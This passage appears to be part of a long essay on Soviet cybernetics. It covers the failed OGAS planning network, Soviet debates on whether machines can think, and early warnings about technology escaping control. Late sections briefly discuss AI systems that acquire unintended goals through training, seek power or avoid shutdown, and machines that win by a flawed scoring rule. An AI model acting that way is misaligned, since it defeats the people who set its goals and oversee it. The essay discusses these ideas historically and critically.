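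Gerovitch builds his main thesis on this change. He calls the official language of Stalin's last years "Newspeak", after George Orwell's novel *1984*, because it let critics win arguments by attaching labels. Cyberneticians offered a different language, "cyberspeak", with terms such as information, feedback and algorithm. They thought it would free science from ideology, since a computer model depends on stated assumptions and anyone can check its results. But once the party had approved these terms, people could use them to gain protection or funding without building a model. Gerovitch argues that the two languages finally merged into "CyberNewspeak".

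Peters builds on Gerovitch's research but finds the story much less exceptional. He sees the early campaign as anti-American and only incidentally anti-cybernetic, since the same press attacked genetics, relativity and a theory of chemical bonds. He regards the later decline as ordinary too, because Russian and Soviet technology often began brilliantly and then stagnated. In his account, the institutions of cybernetics outgrew the ideas meant to unite them. He also notes that the vocabulary suited the rulers from the start, because "feedback" could describe the party's relations with the masses and "noise reduction" could describe censorship.

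Peters is persuasive about the campaign against cybernetics, because critics who had not read a book could hardly object to its contents. He is less convincing about the 1960s. Unlike geneticists, who wanted the state to leave them alone, cyberneticians told the state how to govern. That gave officials a particular reason to take over their language and be careful with their proposals.

American intelligence analysts took the slogans literally. Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how a CIA specialist, John Ford, briefed senior members of the Kennedy administration on the Soviet cybernetic threat on 15 October 1962. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". An expert panel found little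 to fear. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later went to see Soviet automation for himself and could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

### Kitov's plan to share the army's computers

The military used its computers heavily only in emergencies, and Kitov wanted to use the spare capacity at other times. *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch) describes Kitov's proposal for a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and solve economic problems in peacetime. Kitov proposed a nationwide network in 1959 and appears to have been the first person anywhere to propose one for civilian use, according to *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009).

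*A lost cyber utopia* (2020) recounts that the military did not want civilian work on military machines and that Khrushchev never backed the plan. The officers' concern about secrecy was reasonable. Sharing the machines would also have been a problem for civilian planners, who would have lost them at the start of a war, just when the economy needed the most replanning. But relying on civilian computers was worse for the planners, since hardly any existed, and Lithuania had nine in 1968.

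### What OGAS would have done

Viktor Glushkov took up the idea on a larger scale. He drafted a national network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. This network was to be the basis of OGAS.

In its best-known form, the design had three levels. Up to 20,000 terminals at factories and other workplaces would report stocks, orders and output. Up to 200 centres in large cities would store and process these reports for their regions. A main centre in Moscow would combine the results and send plans back down. Glushkov intended to keep the records in data banks spread across the network instead of in a single store. His argument about automated laboratories also applies here. If every measurement goes to one large machine, the flow of data becomes too great, so part of the processing should happen on the spot.

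A small example shows what the computers would have calculated. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel for props and machinery. The planners want 90 tonnes of steel for tractors and tanks. If the mills made only 90 tonnes, the mines would use some of it and the factories would go short. The mills need to make 100 tonnes of steel, which takes 50 tonnes of coal. Mining that coal uses 10 tonnes of steel and leaves 90 for the factories.

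Economists write the general problem as *x = Ax + y*, where *y* lists the goods wanted for final use, *A* is a table of how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other product, and *x* lists the total amounts to produce. There is one equation for each product. A clerk can solve the equations for two products, but an economy has many thousands, and each answer depends on all the others.

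Feedback lets planners adjust the plan when something goes wrong. If a mine floods and the country has only 40 tonnes of coal, the mills can make 80 tonnes of steel, leaving 72 for tractors and tanks. Under an annual plan, factories would discover the shortage when the steel failed to arrive, but with a working network, central planners would learn of the flood at once and recalculate. Soviet economists described the whole economy as an enormous number of connected control loops like this one.

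### The decisions that starved it

Kosygin's government took no decision on Glushkov's draft. Government agencies reviewed, revised and reorganised the proposals for years. In 1963 the state founded an institute in Moscow to develop a computerised planning system. The institute had no building of its own, and when it got its first computer in 1967, the staff had to install it in a local school.

The institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open its network to civilian use. The ministry replied that it received all the money it requested for technology, while the economists received none. "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money," it added, according to Baltic Worlds.

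A government decree of December 1967 called for a network of computing centres and new factories to build computers. According to *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), which draws on declassified party and government files, funding fell well short of the plan. In 1968 the United States produced 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, and the gap in computing power was 65-fold.

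Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost at least 100 billion roubles and expected the savings to repay this fivefold over fifteen years. On 1 October 1970 the leadership rejected his request for funds, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The 1971 party congress then endorsed only local management systems. A digest from RAND, an American research organisation, reported that the five-year plan adopted that November did not reflect even the congress's emphasis on computers, and that Glushkov now called an overall network premature. He then pursued a more limited network of computing centres, which was also underfunded. In 1982 he still complained that no team in the country was large enough for the work.

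### Separate systems for separate ministries

The state did spend heavily on computers for management, but it did so factory by factory. Glushkov's institute developed one system for a plant in Lviv and another for the Kuntsevo radio plant in Moscow. Glushkov meant both as standard models that other factories could adapt. He estimated that a standard system took 25 to 30 times as much initial work as a system for one plant. He obtained orders requiring 600 systems in nine ministries to follow the Kuntsevo model.

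By his account, only one ministry really did so. Others put the word "Kuntsevo" on the systems they already had. Each ministry ended up with its own system, and the systems could not exchange data. Nautilus reports that, as a result, the number of documents passing through the Soviet economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures.

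The computer industry itself had the faults that computers were supposed to correct. In 1971 it exceeded its planned output in roubles by 14 per cent, but Bodrova and colleagues found that much of the surplus came from parts that factories within the same ministry supplied to one another, and from small calculating machines made beyond the plan. Factories built five of the 20 planned computers of a new model, the R-20. Six that reached customers in 1972 stood idle, largely because the ministry delivered such machines without software. Organisations that failed to install their computers on time were given no target for installing them the following year, so nobody answered for the failure.

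### Why OGAS failed

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters blames unregulated competition between Soviet agencies for money and control, which he says made a socialist state behave like a disorderly market. By contrast, he attributes the success of ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet that went online in 1969, to well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers. The Defence Ministry's reply to the economists closely fits his explanation of the Soviet case.

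Gerovitch puts more weight on power. Ministers could bargain over targets, hide reserves and do favours because only they knew what their factories could produce. A network that gave Moscow the same figures would have taken away this discretion. Glushkov saw a smaller version of the problem in his own institute. He wanted his deputies to delegate routine decisions, but they refused to give up allocating flats, because control over housing gave them their real power.

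Glushkov's story of the Kuntsevo model suggests that fear of losing discretion was only part of the trouble, though it is one man's account of his own project. The ministry that adopted the standard system had as much discretion to lose as the other eight, but it had started late and had no large system of its own to abandon. The others may have been protecting years of work as much as their secrets.

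Cost cannot be the whole explanation either, because the state paid for military computing and for hundreds of incompatible systems. Rivalry and the fear of losing power best explain why officials refused to connect the systems they had. But even a willing government would have struggled to build OGAS on Glushkov's scale. Soviet factories produced only 17 of the powerful BESM-6 computers in 1971, and a network with 20,000 terminals needed equipment and software that the industry could not supply. More money would not have fixed this quickly.

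Even if the network had been completed, it might have failed. Managers already reported false figures to make their results look better, and sending those figures faster would not have corrected them. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on Wiesner's panel, observed that Soviet planners collected a great deal of data but that nobody had worked out how to use it. Some liberal reformers also opposed OGAS, because they thought the economy already had too much central control. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the planned network as rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West. ARPANET's founders had the advantage of aiming only to let research groups share computers.

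### Who sets the goal?

In 1962 about a thousand specialists met in Moscow and defined cybernetics as the science of the "purposeful control of complex dynamic systems". They did not specify whose purpose the control should serve. This hardly matters with a thermostat, because the person who sets it also feels the result. It matters more in a planned economy, where the leaders set targets that other people have to live with.

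The steel example has the same gap. The equation gives the amounts to produce once somebody has chosen the 90 tonnes, and it shows what is left after the mine floods. The planners still have to decide whether the tractors or the tanks should go short. Berg's promise of "optimal" planning had this weakness too, since a plan can be optimal only for a particular purpose. The Soviet AI researcher Dmitry Pospelov later developed "situational management" for systems too complicated to describe with equations, but someone still had to judge which outcomes were good.

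Reformers hoped that objective calculation would limit arbitrary power. *A lost cyber utopia* quotes Gerovitch's point that they relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". In the disputes over OGAS, officials fought over which of them would have the data and give the orders, and no one was afraid that the computers would choose aims of their own.

Wiener had thought about this problem before Soviet planners took up his ideas. He wrote that control over the means of communication was the strongest force pushing a society out of balance, and he accused politicians in both Washington and Moscow of using it. A government that censors its critics can still measure its steel output and correct a shortfall, but it is much less likely to learn that people wanted something other than steel.

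## Did Soviet thinkers believe that a machine could think?

Most Soviet writers who discussed the question believed that a machine could not think. They regarded a computer as a tool that helps people think, and so did the scientists who led Soviet research on artificial intelligence. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov disagreed. He held in 1961 that materialists had no good reason to rule out an artificial thinking being, although he thought the machines of his day were nowhere near thinking.

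Not all supporters of cybernetics agreed with Kolmogorov. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, finds that many of them, like orthodox Marxist philosophers, refused to compare minds with machines. They argued that machines calculate but cannot create, and that human thought is a product of society, developed over many generations, so nobody could explain it by examining a brain or a device.

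### Kolmogorov's test for a thinking being

Kolmogorov gave his lecture "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University in April 1961. He began with Friedrich Engels's definition of life as the form in which protein bodies exist. The definition had worked well on Earth, but Kolmogorov thought space travellers might meet living things made of something else, perhaps resembling mould spread over rocks. People would then have to judge from the creatures' behaviour and organisation whether they were alive or could think.

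Kolmogorov applied the same standard to machines. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) reprinted the lecture with a summary of its main claims. Kolmogorov argued that if a material system can discuss the problems of modern science intelligently, people must accept that it thinks. He regarded a human being as a material system too, very complex but finite. He also held that a system of very many elements, each acting only "arithmetically", may acquire properties that none of the elements has. He therefore concluded that people could in principle build a thinking being. Philosophers call this view functionalism, because it defines a mind by what it does, whatever it is made of.

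Kolmogorov rejected two quick arguments that machines cannot think. The first defined a machine so narrowly that it could not think or reproduce by definition, which he considered a refusal to discuss the question. The second used a result from mathematical logic: any sufficiently rich formal system contains questions that cannot be answered within it. Some people inferred that a machine could only work inside such a system, while a person could find the missing answers. Kolmogorov replied that this argument assumes a person who can answer every question correctly and calculate without limit. People could not think by that standard either, and he joked that humanity would have to settle the stars to make room for the calculations.

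Kolmogorov was much less impressed by existing machines. Serious journals were reporting on computers that composed music, and he explained how one might work. Programmers store about 70 hymns in its memory. The computer takes the first four notes of one hymn, finds the hymns that contain the same sequence, picks one at random and copies the next note. It then repeats the search with the latest four notes. If it searches for seven notes at a time, hardly any two hymns match, so it copies a single hymn to the end. If it searches for two, so many match that the result is a jumble. Kolmogorov thought that such programs imitated only the outward features of composition, since nobody could yet say how a being that wants music differs from one that does not.

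Ernest Kolman, the party philosopher who had helped to rehabilitate cybernetics, answered Kolmogorov in an article titled "Machine Cannot Live, and Mold Cannot Think!" Kolman granted that Engels's definition of life was too narrow, but complained that a definition can be stretched until it proves anything, as when someone classes dogs with chairs because both have four legs. He wrote that machines come from human labour, while human beings come from natural evolution. He argued that a machine writes its own program or forms a hypothesis only because its designers programmed it to. Kolman also quoted an earlier encyclopedia article in which Kolmogorov himself had written that machines carry out auxiliary operations for purposes that people set.

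Kolman and Kolmogorov both relied on the Marxist principle that enough change in quantity produces a new quality. Kolman used it to explain why life is more than complicated mechanics, and Kolmogorov applied it to computers in his claim about arithmetical elements. Kolman offered little reason why the principle should hold for living cells but not for circuits, beyond their different origins. But he was right that an artificial mind was a hypothesis in the 1960s, and he asked only that its supporters acknowledge this.

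### The stadium that translated Portuguese

In the same year as Kolmogorov's lecture, the physicist Anatoly Mickevich published a short story called "The Game" under the name Anatoly Dneprov. hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018) gives the full text in English. In the story, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a game in Moscow's Lenin Stadium. They sit in blocks on the grass, and each receives strings of 0s and 1s from a neighbour, applies a simple rule to them and passes on the result. The narrator passes on only the first four digits. After several hot hours, one bored student slips away, and the narrator starts passing his numbers to someone else.

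The next day Zarubin explains that the delegates had acted as a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgians stored the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. Together they had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knew Portuguese. The translation read that the greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous "ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", but the student's departure had garbled it.

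Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think, since the people who served as the parts of this one had no idea what they were doing. A delegate named Golovin objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, because a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Golovin sits down after Zarubin jokes that, in that case, the air above the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could conceive.

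Golovin gave up too easily. If a whole can understand only what its parts understand, then nobody understands Portuguese, because no neuron does. Kolmogorov's remark about arithmetical elements points to the same mistake. Whether the stadium understood the sentence depends on what the players did together, so asking them one by one cannot settle it. Zarubin's joke makes the alternative sound absurd but gives no argument against it.

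The American philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980, apparently without knowing the story. He imagined himself alone in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back good answers, but he understands no Chinese. Searle inferred that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, because a computer running it has nothing he lacks.

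The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the most common reply, which is the same as Golovin's. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Zarubin could not give this answer, because no single player could take the place of the whole stadium. For this reason, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks that reasoning from part to whole is an even more glaring error when a crowd does the work.

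Other philosophers reply to Searle that a program running in his head might create a second mind that understands Chinese even though he does not. His ignorance would then be no better evidence about that mind than a player's ignorance is about the stadium. Searle and Zarubin also reach different conclusions. Searle accepted that the brain is a machine that thinks, and denied only that a program alone would be enough for thinking. Zarubin calls thinking "a higher form of motion of living matter", which is the language of dialectical materialism, but he never explains why the matter must be alive.

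None of this shows that the stadium did understand. The spoiled word is better evidence that it did not than anything the players could report about themselves. A person who understood the sentence would have guessed that "ekkedt" should be "effort", but the stadium had no way to detect the error. It could only translate the sentence, so it would also have failed Kolmogorov's test. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whom Soviet engineers read widely, rejected Searle's room for a related reason. Picha (2021), in *The Gramophone*, traces Lem's objection to the naive picture of computation in such thought experiments. Dneprov was probably right about the Ural, but his story does not prove the same of every possible machine.

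### Ilyenkov and Lotman on thought as a shared activity

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), an unorthodox Marxist philosopher, disagreed with both Kolmogorov and his critics about where intelligence comes from. He held that it comes from what generations of people do together, using tools, language and the rest of their material culture. In his view, a brain is necessary, but it thinks only because the person takes part in this activity. In a 1966 article with two colleagues, he wrote that Western engineers were confused about "man and machine" because they had failed to see it as a social problem, about a relation between people that machines mediate.

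His best example was Alexander Suvorov, a pupil at a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, who later earned a doctorate in psychology. Students once asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed if all knowledge comes through the senses. *The philosophical disability of reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) recounts his reply that deaf-blind people do see and hear, through the eyes of their friends and of all humankind.

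Suvorov's case is good evidence that a mind can develop with very little sight or hearing if other people share what they know. It does not show that the brain is of minor importance, since Suvorov's brain had to learn all this. The case also gives some support to those who believe in machine minds, because Suvorov acquired a culture through an alphabet that people spelled out by touch, which suggests that a narrow channel need not prevent learning. Ilyenkov could answer that a child lives among people and acts with them, while a computer merely receives data. In Chukhrov's account, Ilyenkov thought that an artificial mind would require a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one. That condition is very demanding, but it leaves machine thought possible.

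Ilyenkov also argued that thought develops by working through contradictions, and that a computer, whose logic excludes them, can only remove them. His satirical story "The Mystery of the Black Box" illustrates this through an inventor, Adam Adamich, who builds machines that keep improving themselves. One of them, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on Earth. It is programmed to keep improving, but there is nothing left to hear. The machines set up a Black Box that swallows such contradictions. In the end they find Adam Adamich guilty of thinking too much, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

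This argument is mistaken because the logic a computer runs on is different from the material it can handle. A program that always follows its rules can still store two witnesses' conflicting accounts, compare them and look for an explanation. Soviet researchers later designed models for approximate or inconsistent reasoning.

Some Soviet philosophers used Marxism to reach the opposite conclusion from Ilyenkov's. Arkady Ursul and a co-author argued that if society forms each person's consciousness, then consciousness belongs to a larger system, and scientists can model systems. This argument is hard to answer from Ilyenkov's position, because calling thought social changes what an engineer would have to model but doesn't show that modeling it is impossible.

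Yuri Lotman was the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics (the study of signs) and, unlike Ilyenkov, readily used the vocabulary of cybernetics. In a 1977 article he proposed that a theory of artificial intelligence should begin with culture, which he regarded as a collective consciousness, and only then turn to the individual mind. Large language models now learn from an enormous collection of human writing. Their success supports his view that much of what people call intelligence is stored in texts, although their builders did not get the idea from him.

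### Ilyenkov's dying universe

In the 1950s, before he wrote about computers, Ilyenkov assigned thought a role in the history of the universe in *Cosmology of the Spirit* (Ilyenkov, 2017). He called the work a "philosophical-poetic phantasmagoria". It was too heretical to publish in his lifetime and came out only in the late 1980s.

He reasoned that matter is infinite in space and time, so thinking beings must always exist somewhere. He also claimed that nothing can be more highly organised than a thinking brain, because thought could never understand such a thing and admitting it would bring back God under another name. He then turned to the heat that stars radiate into space. If nothing reverses this loss, everything ends at the same low temperature. A universe that had existed for ever would already have reached this state, so he concluded that some process must gather the lost energy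 again.

Ilyenkov suggested that thinking beings carry out this process. At the height of their powers, when their part of the universe is growing cold, they deliberately set off a chain reaction that turns the cold matter into burning gas. The explosion kills them, but new stars form from the gas, and new thinking beings eventually emerge. Ilyenkov had discussed such questions with the scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov. According to e-flux's *Contingency and Necessity in Evald Ilyenkov's Communist Cosmology*, Kuznetsov believed that life's function is to counteract the dispersal of energy.

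Ilyenkov's idea resembles those of the cosmists in its scale and its language of debt. Nikolai Fedorov wanted the living to repay their ancestors by raising them from the dead, whereas in Ilyenkov's account thinking beings repay nature by dying. Ilyenkov saw no reason to mourn the eventual end of humanity.

Ilyenkov's physics is wrong. Cosmologists now estimate that the universe began expanding about 13.8 billion years ago, so it need not have cooled completely yet. He also assumed that breaking up ever smaller structures always releases more energy, but splitting an iron nucleus takes energy. His claim about the brain is a weak reason to rule out superintelligence, because even if nothing could be higher than thought, something could still think much better than people do.

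### How "tool, not thinker" shaped Soviet AI

Artificial intelligence became an official field in 1973, when the Academy of Sciences set up a council for it under Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general. He campaigned for more money and people because, by his count, only about 250 specialists worked on AI in the Soviet Union in 1986, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. That same year, he told the academy that AI in the literal sense of the words "does not exist and will not exist".

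He saw no conflict between the two positions. He thought a computer produces the results of creative work because people have put their knowledge into it, so a chess match between computers is really a match between programmers. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that programmers can lose to their own programs, since they may have supplied the rules for choosing a move without supplying the winning move itself.

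Dmitry Pospelov, not to be confused with Germogen Pospelov, led the main research programme. He was more cautious about the future, saying in 1976 that no program could *yet* imitate human intelligence. He designed situational management for systems such as seaports and cities, as an alternative to describing them with equations.

He developed it partly in opposition to the General Problem Solver, an American program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin compared that program to someone in a maze who chooses the best of several given paths at each turn. They objected that in real life the paths are not given. A port manager with a broken crane has to work out what the options are before choosing one. A machine would therefore need its own model of the world, and Pospelov looked for one in the way people describe things. Pushkin's studies of railway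 dispatchers were an important source.

A port shows roughly how the method works. The program first describes the situation as a set of relations between things. For example, a ship carrying fruit is waiting, the nearest free crane is "quite far" from it, and the berth next to the crane is empty. Terms such as "quite far" and "very close" replace exact distances, and the program uses special rules to reason with them. It then assigns the description to a known type of situation, such as "urgent cargo, no crane at the berth". Each type has one or more suitable actions, such as moving the ship to the crane. If several actions are possible, the program works out the likely result of each and compares them. The approach is practical because a port has far more possible situations than actions, so many situations can share one response.

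The knowledge in such a system comes from experienced staff, who know which differences matter and what usually works. The designers turn this knowledge into descriptions and rules. Pospelov also drew on literary scholars such as Vladimir Propp, who had analysed the standard roles and events in fairy tales, because a program needed similar patterns for typical situations. The method suited the belief that a computer extends human thought but does not think itself.

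Germogen Pospelov hoped to use AI on a larger scale. In the 1980s he tested "Granite", a project meant to join the separate management systems of Soviet industry into one network and coordinate the planning bodies above them. Viktor Glushkov had wanted something similar from OGAS, but "Granite" used written descriptions and expert judgement alongside numbers, so that officials could work on a problem together through the network.

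The two Pospelovs' definition of AI left out much important research. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, studied how a program can learn a rule from examples. Given a set of pictures already sorted into two groups, the program looks for a rule that separates them, and their theory gives conditions under which the rule will probably work on new pictures too. This work became a foundation of statistical learning. Kirtchik notes that neither man belonged to the academy's AI bodies, which also did not count as AI the Soviet program Kaissa, which became world computer chess champion. Kaissa searched through possible moves without imitating how people play. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a program that did imitate a chess master's thinking. His program fitted the Soviet idea of AI much better, but he never got it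 to play competitively.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis could still do their work under other labels, but the theory of AI suffered because the Soviet definition of AI placed programs that learn rules from examples in another field. These programs are the hardest case for anyone who believes that machines contain only what programmers put in.

### Can a machine find what nobody put into it?

The hymn machine that Kolmogorov described could only recombine notes from stored hymns, and when it searched for long matches it just copied. Many Soviet writers extended this judgement to machines in general. In the preface to their collection, Berg and colleagues maintained that machines act only according to a human design, even if those machines build improved versions of themselves.

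Mathematical results from 2026 count heavily against the claim. In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026), calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. A program checked each step of the disproof and accepted it. People could not have put the answer into the model, because they did not have it. They often gave little guidance, too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that an OpenAI model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

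The model may only have recombined steps it had learned from mathematicians, but every proof, including Kolmogorov's, is a combination of accepted steps. If that makes a result unoriginal, human mathematicians are unoriginal too. The preface's version of the objection can't be refuted, but only because no achievement could count against it, since whatever a machine achieves, its designers made it capable of achieving it. When Golovin's room-mate in "The Game" says that a machine has to be programmed, Golovin asks him whether he lives without a program himself.

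Ilyenkov and Lotman's argument about society holds up better, because intelligence of this kind does depend on a culture. The model learned from mathematics that generations of people had built up, and people had stated the conjecture, decided that it mattered and agreed on what a proof is. But a human mathematician depends on the same culture, so this dependence cannot show that the machine does not think. A correct proof also does not show that the machine understands or experiences anything, and on this point Zarubin's distinction between thinking and imitating it remains open.

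Kolman's claim about purposes also looks stronger than the claim about creativity, since people chose the problems that the model solved. But Kolmogorov had noticed that living things have purposes that evolution produced and nobody assigned, and he wanted cybernetics to explain how this happens. Training can also give a machine an aim that its makers did not intend, as with the agent that kept going to the place where its coin used to be.

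The Soviet view of the computer as a tool gives little assurance that people can control it. Dmitry Pospelov designed his systems for situations too complicated for people to manage unaided. In such a situation, an operator who is certain that the machine cannot think may still be unable to tell whether its decision is wrong.

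## Did anyone in the Soviet Union warn that technology could escape human control?

Several people did, but none made the full argument that AI could end human control. The physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov imagined machines that multiply, compete and kill their inventor. Soviet readers also had translations of Norbert Wiener and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who both worried about machines that people could not understand or correct in time. The mathematician Nikita Moiseev and his colleagues warned about an existing technology, nuclear weapons. In 1983 they calculated that a nuclear war could darken and freeze whole continents.

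### Crabs that fight over metal

Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" appeared in 1958, three years before "The Game", his story about why machines cannot think. The machines in "Crabs on the Island" don't think either. A military engineer called Cookling lands on a small tropical island with the narrator, Bud, and ten crates. The blog post *Read “Crabs on the Island,” sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019) reprints the opening in English. The two men spend three days scattering ingots of iron, copper and zinc, then unpack a metal crab that weighs less than ten pounds and runs on sunlight. Cookling says he has come to test Darwin's theory. By morning there are two crabs, and he shouts, "It was born during the night!" (quoted in Larque Press, 2018).

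Cookling's experiment depends on replication, variation and selection. Each crab turns metal into another crab, so their number keeps doubling. If every crab built one copy a day and the crates held two tonnes of metal, about 440 crabs would have used it all by the ninth day. The copies differ slightly, and some happen to be stronger or faster. Once the loose metal is gone, a crab can build another only by taking a rival apart, so the designs that win fights spread. Cookling wants this because he expects it to produce a better weapon, a crab that an army could release in enemy territory to eat the tanks and guns. But the crabs take metal wherever they find it, and one finally kills Cookling for the metal in his false teeth.

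The story resembles the current argument that training can give an AI system an unintended goal. Cookling wanted crabs that would disarm an enemy, but the fights on the island favoured any crab that gained metal, no matter whose metal it was. The crab that kills Cookling also does not need to be hostile to him, since he is carrying something it can use.

Unlike a superintelligence, the crabs cannot plan or deceive anyone. The first crab moves back into the sun when Bud's shadow falls on it, but Cookling presumably built in that reflex. The argument about AI concerns systems that work out for themselves that they need power and should avoid shutdown. The crabs are dangerous because they multiply and have no off switch, so they resemble an invasive species more than a cunning opponent. With enough warning, people could have starved them of metal.

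Soviet readers could also take the story as a satire on Western militarism, since Cookling works for an admiralty and lies about his purpose. The story also appeared in a 1974 American textbook, which Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) uses as the source for its review.

### Lem and the machine nobody designed

Lem's *Summa Technologiae* came out in Polish in 1964 and in Russian in 1968. In a chapter on "intelectronics", his word for the engineering of intelligence, he asks whether people could build an intelligence amplifier, a machine that exceeds human thought as an engine exceeds human muscle. He sees no reason in principle why they could not. The builders would not have to understand how it worked, because people already use their own brains without understanding them. Engineers could let such a machine evolve instead of designing it, and would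 then have what cyberneticians call a black box, a device that gives useful answers by a process nobody can follow.

Under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem considers letting a black box govern a society. He worries that a machine tasked with keeping society stable might succeed by means nobody had thought to forbid, in steps people failed to notice. He does not expect it to lust for power. His warning is among the closest to present arguments about AI that were available to Soviet readers, because the machine is more capable than its makers and the trouble comes from a goal they chose.

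Lem reached this position largely on his own. The writer Marek Oramus told Culture.pl that Lem wrote the book with almost no access to Western futurology, although he knew cybernetics. Soviet readers had the book more than forty years before a complete English translation appeared in the 2010s. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (2026) attributes the book's small effect in the English-speaking world to the late translation.

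The book's wide readership does not show that readers shared the worry. Lem was describing what could happen, not prophesying, and he offered no programme for preventing it. He later compared the book to a climbing guide, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak.

### Wiener's warning and the official answer

One of Wiener's two worries about machines was about the people who would own them. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which Peters quotes, he wrote that the new science was helping to concentrate power in the hands of "the most unscrupulous". He saw only "a very slight hope" that its benefits would outweigh this.

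He also worried about machines that do exactly what people ask. He liked to illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In January 1960 *Time* printed a more technical version of this warning, which the quotation collection *Norbert Wiener* reproduces. Suppose a machine learns strategy by playing war games. Its programmers must give it a rule for deciding who has won, and the machine improves by that rule alone. If the rule leaves out something the country cares about, the machine may recommend a policy that wins "on points" and destroys the nation. Wiener added that machines act so much faster than people that human criticism may come too late.

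A few months later he went to Moscow, where the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control met in the summer of 1960. Soviet scientists welcomed him as a celebrity, ten years after the press had called him a charlatan. They had made him politically acceptable by presenting him as an American anti-capitalist in the 1955 article that rehabilitated cybernetics, according to *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*. Soviet writers could therefore treat his worry about owners as a criticism of the United States, but his worry about literal instructions applied to any country with a powerful machine. Russian readers could study the second worry at length from 1966, when his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, appeared in translation.

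The standard Soviet answer was that capitalism made machines dangerous, not anything in the machines themselves. This came from Karl Marx, who distinguished machinery from how capitalists use it. A machine that could shorten the working day lengthens it instead when the owner wants more profit. On this view, automation causes unemployment and robots become weapons because someone gains from dismissing workers or waging war. Under public ownership, the same machines would save everyone labour. This reasoning also helped the Soviet state change its mind about computers. Nautilus recounts that in 1950 Boris Agapov mocked American businessmen who "love information". By the 1960s, Soviet reformers wanted computers to process economic information for the whole country.

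The answer is a reasonable reply to fears about unemployment, since the effects of automation do depend on who gets the savings, but it doesn't address the problem with Wiener's war-game machine. Public ownership changes who writes the scoring rule, but socialist planners can leave something out of it as easily as an American general can. In Kirtchik's account, Soviet writers took a computer's strict obedience to rules as a sign that it was only a tool. Wiener thought the danger was that a machine would strictly follow a badly chosen rule.

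Some Americans held much the same belief, that only the user matters, without drawing on Marxism, the official philosophy that backed it in the Soviet Union. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 American magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, which can be a tool for eating or a weapon. He said that nobody bans knives just because people can kill with them.

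### The nuclear winter of 1983

Moiseev began his career computing missile trajectories. In the late 1970s he set up two groups at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow to model the climate and the biosphere, as his colleague Tarko recalls in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks gave the groups an urgent problem to work on when they pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires whose smoke could block sunlight. An American team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan then calculated the effect of smoke from burning cities and called the result "nuclear winter".

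The American team had modelled a single column of air, with no winds and no ocean. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at Moiseev's centre, ran the first three-dimensional simulation. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes their model, which was coarse. Each grid cell covered 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, or about 1,300 by 1,700 kilometres near the equator, and the atmosphere had only two layers. The model used annual average sunlight, so it had no seasons. The two men ran it once, for 400 simulated days.

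The simulation assumed a war that used 10,000 megatons of explosives. Temperatures on land fell far below freezing, and winds spread the smoke around the world. Tarko gives a drop of 10 to 50°C over the northern continents within 15 days. The Computing Centre also simulated a war of 100 megatons, aimed entirely at cities. The resulting winter was almost as severe, though it lasted only two or three months. If these figures are right, a country would suffer from its own attack even if no one retaliated.

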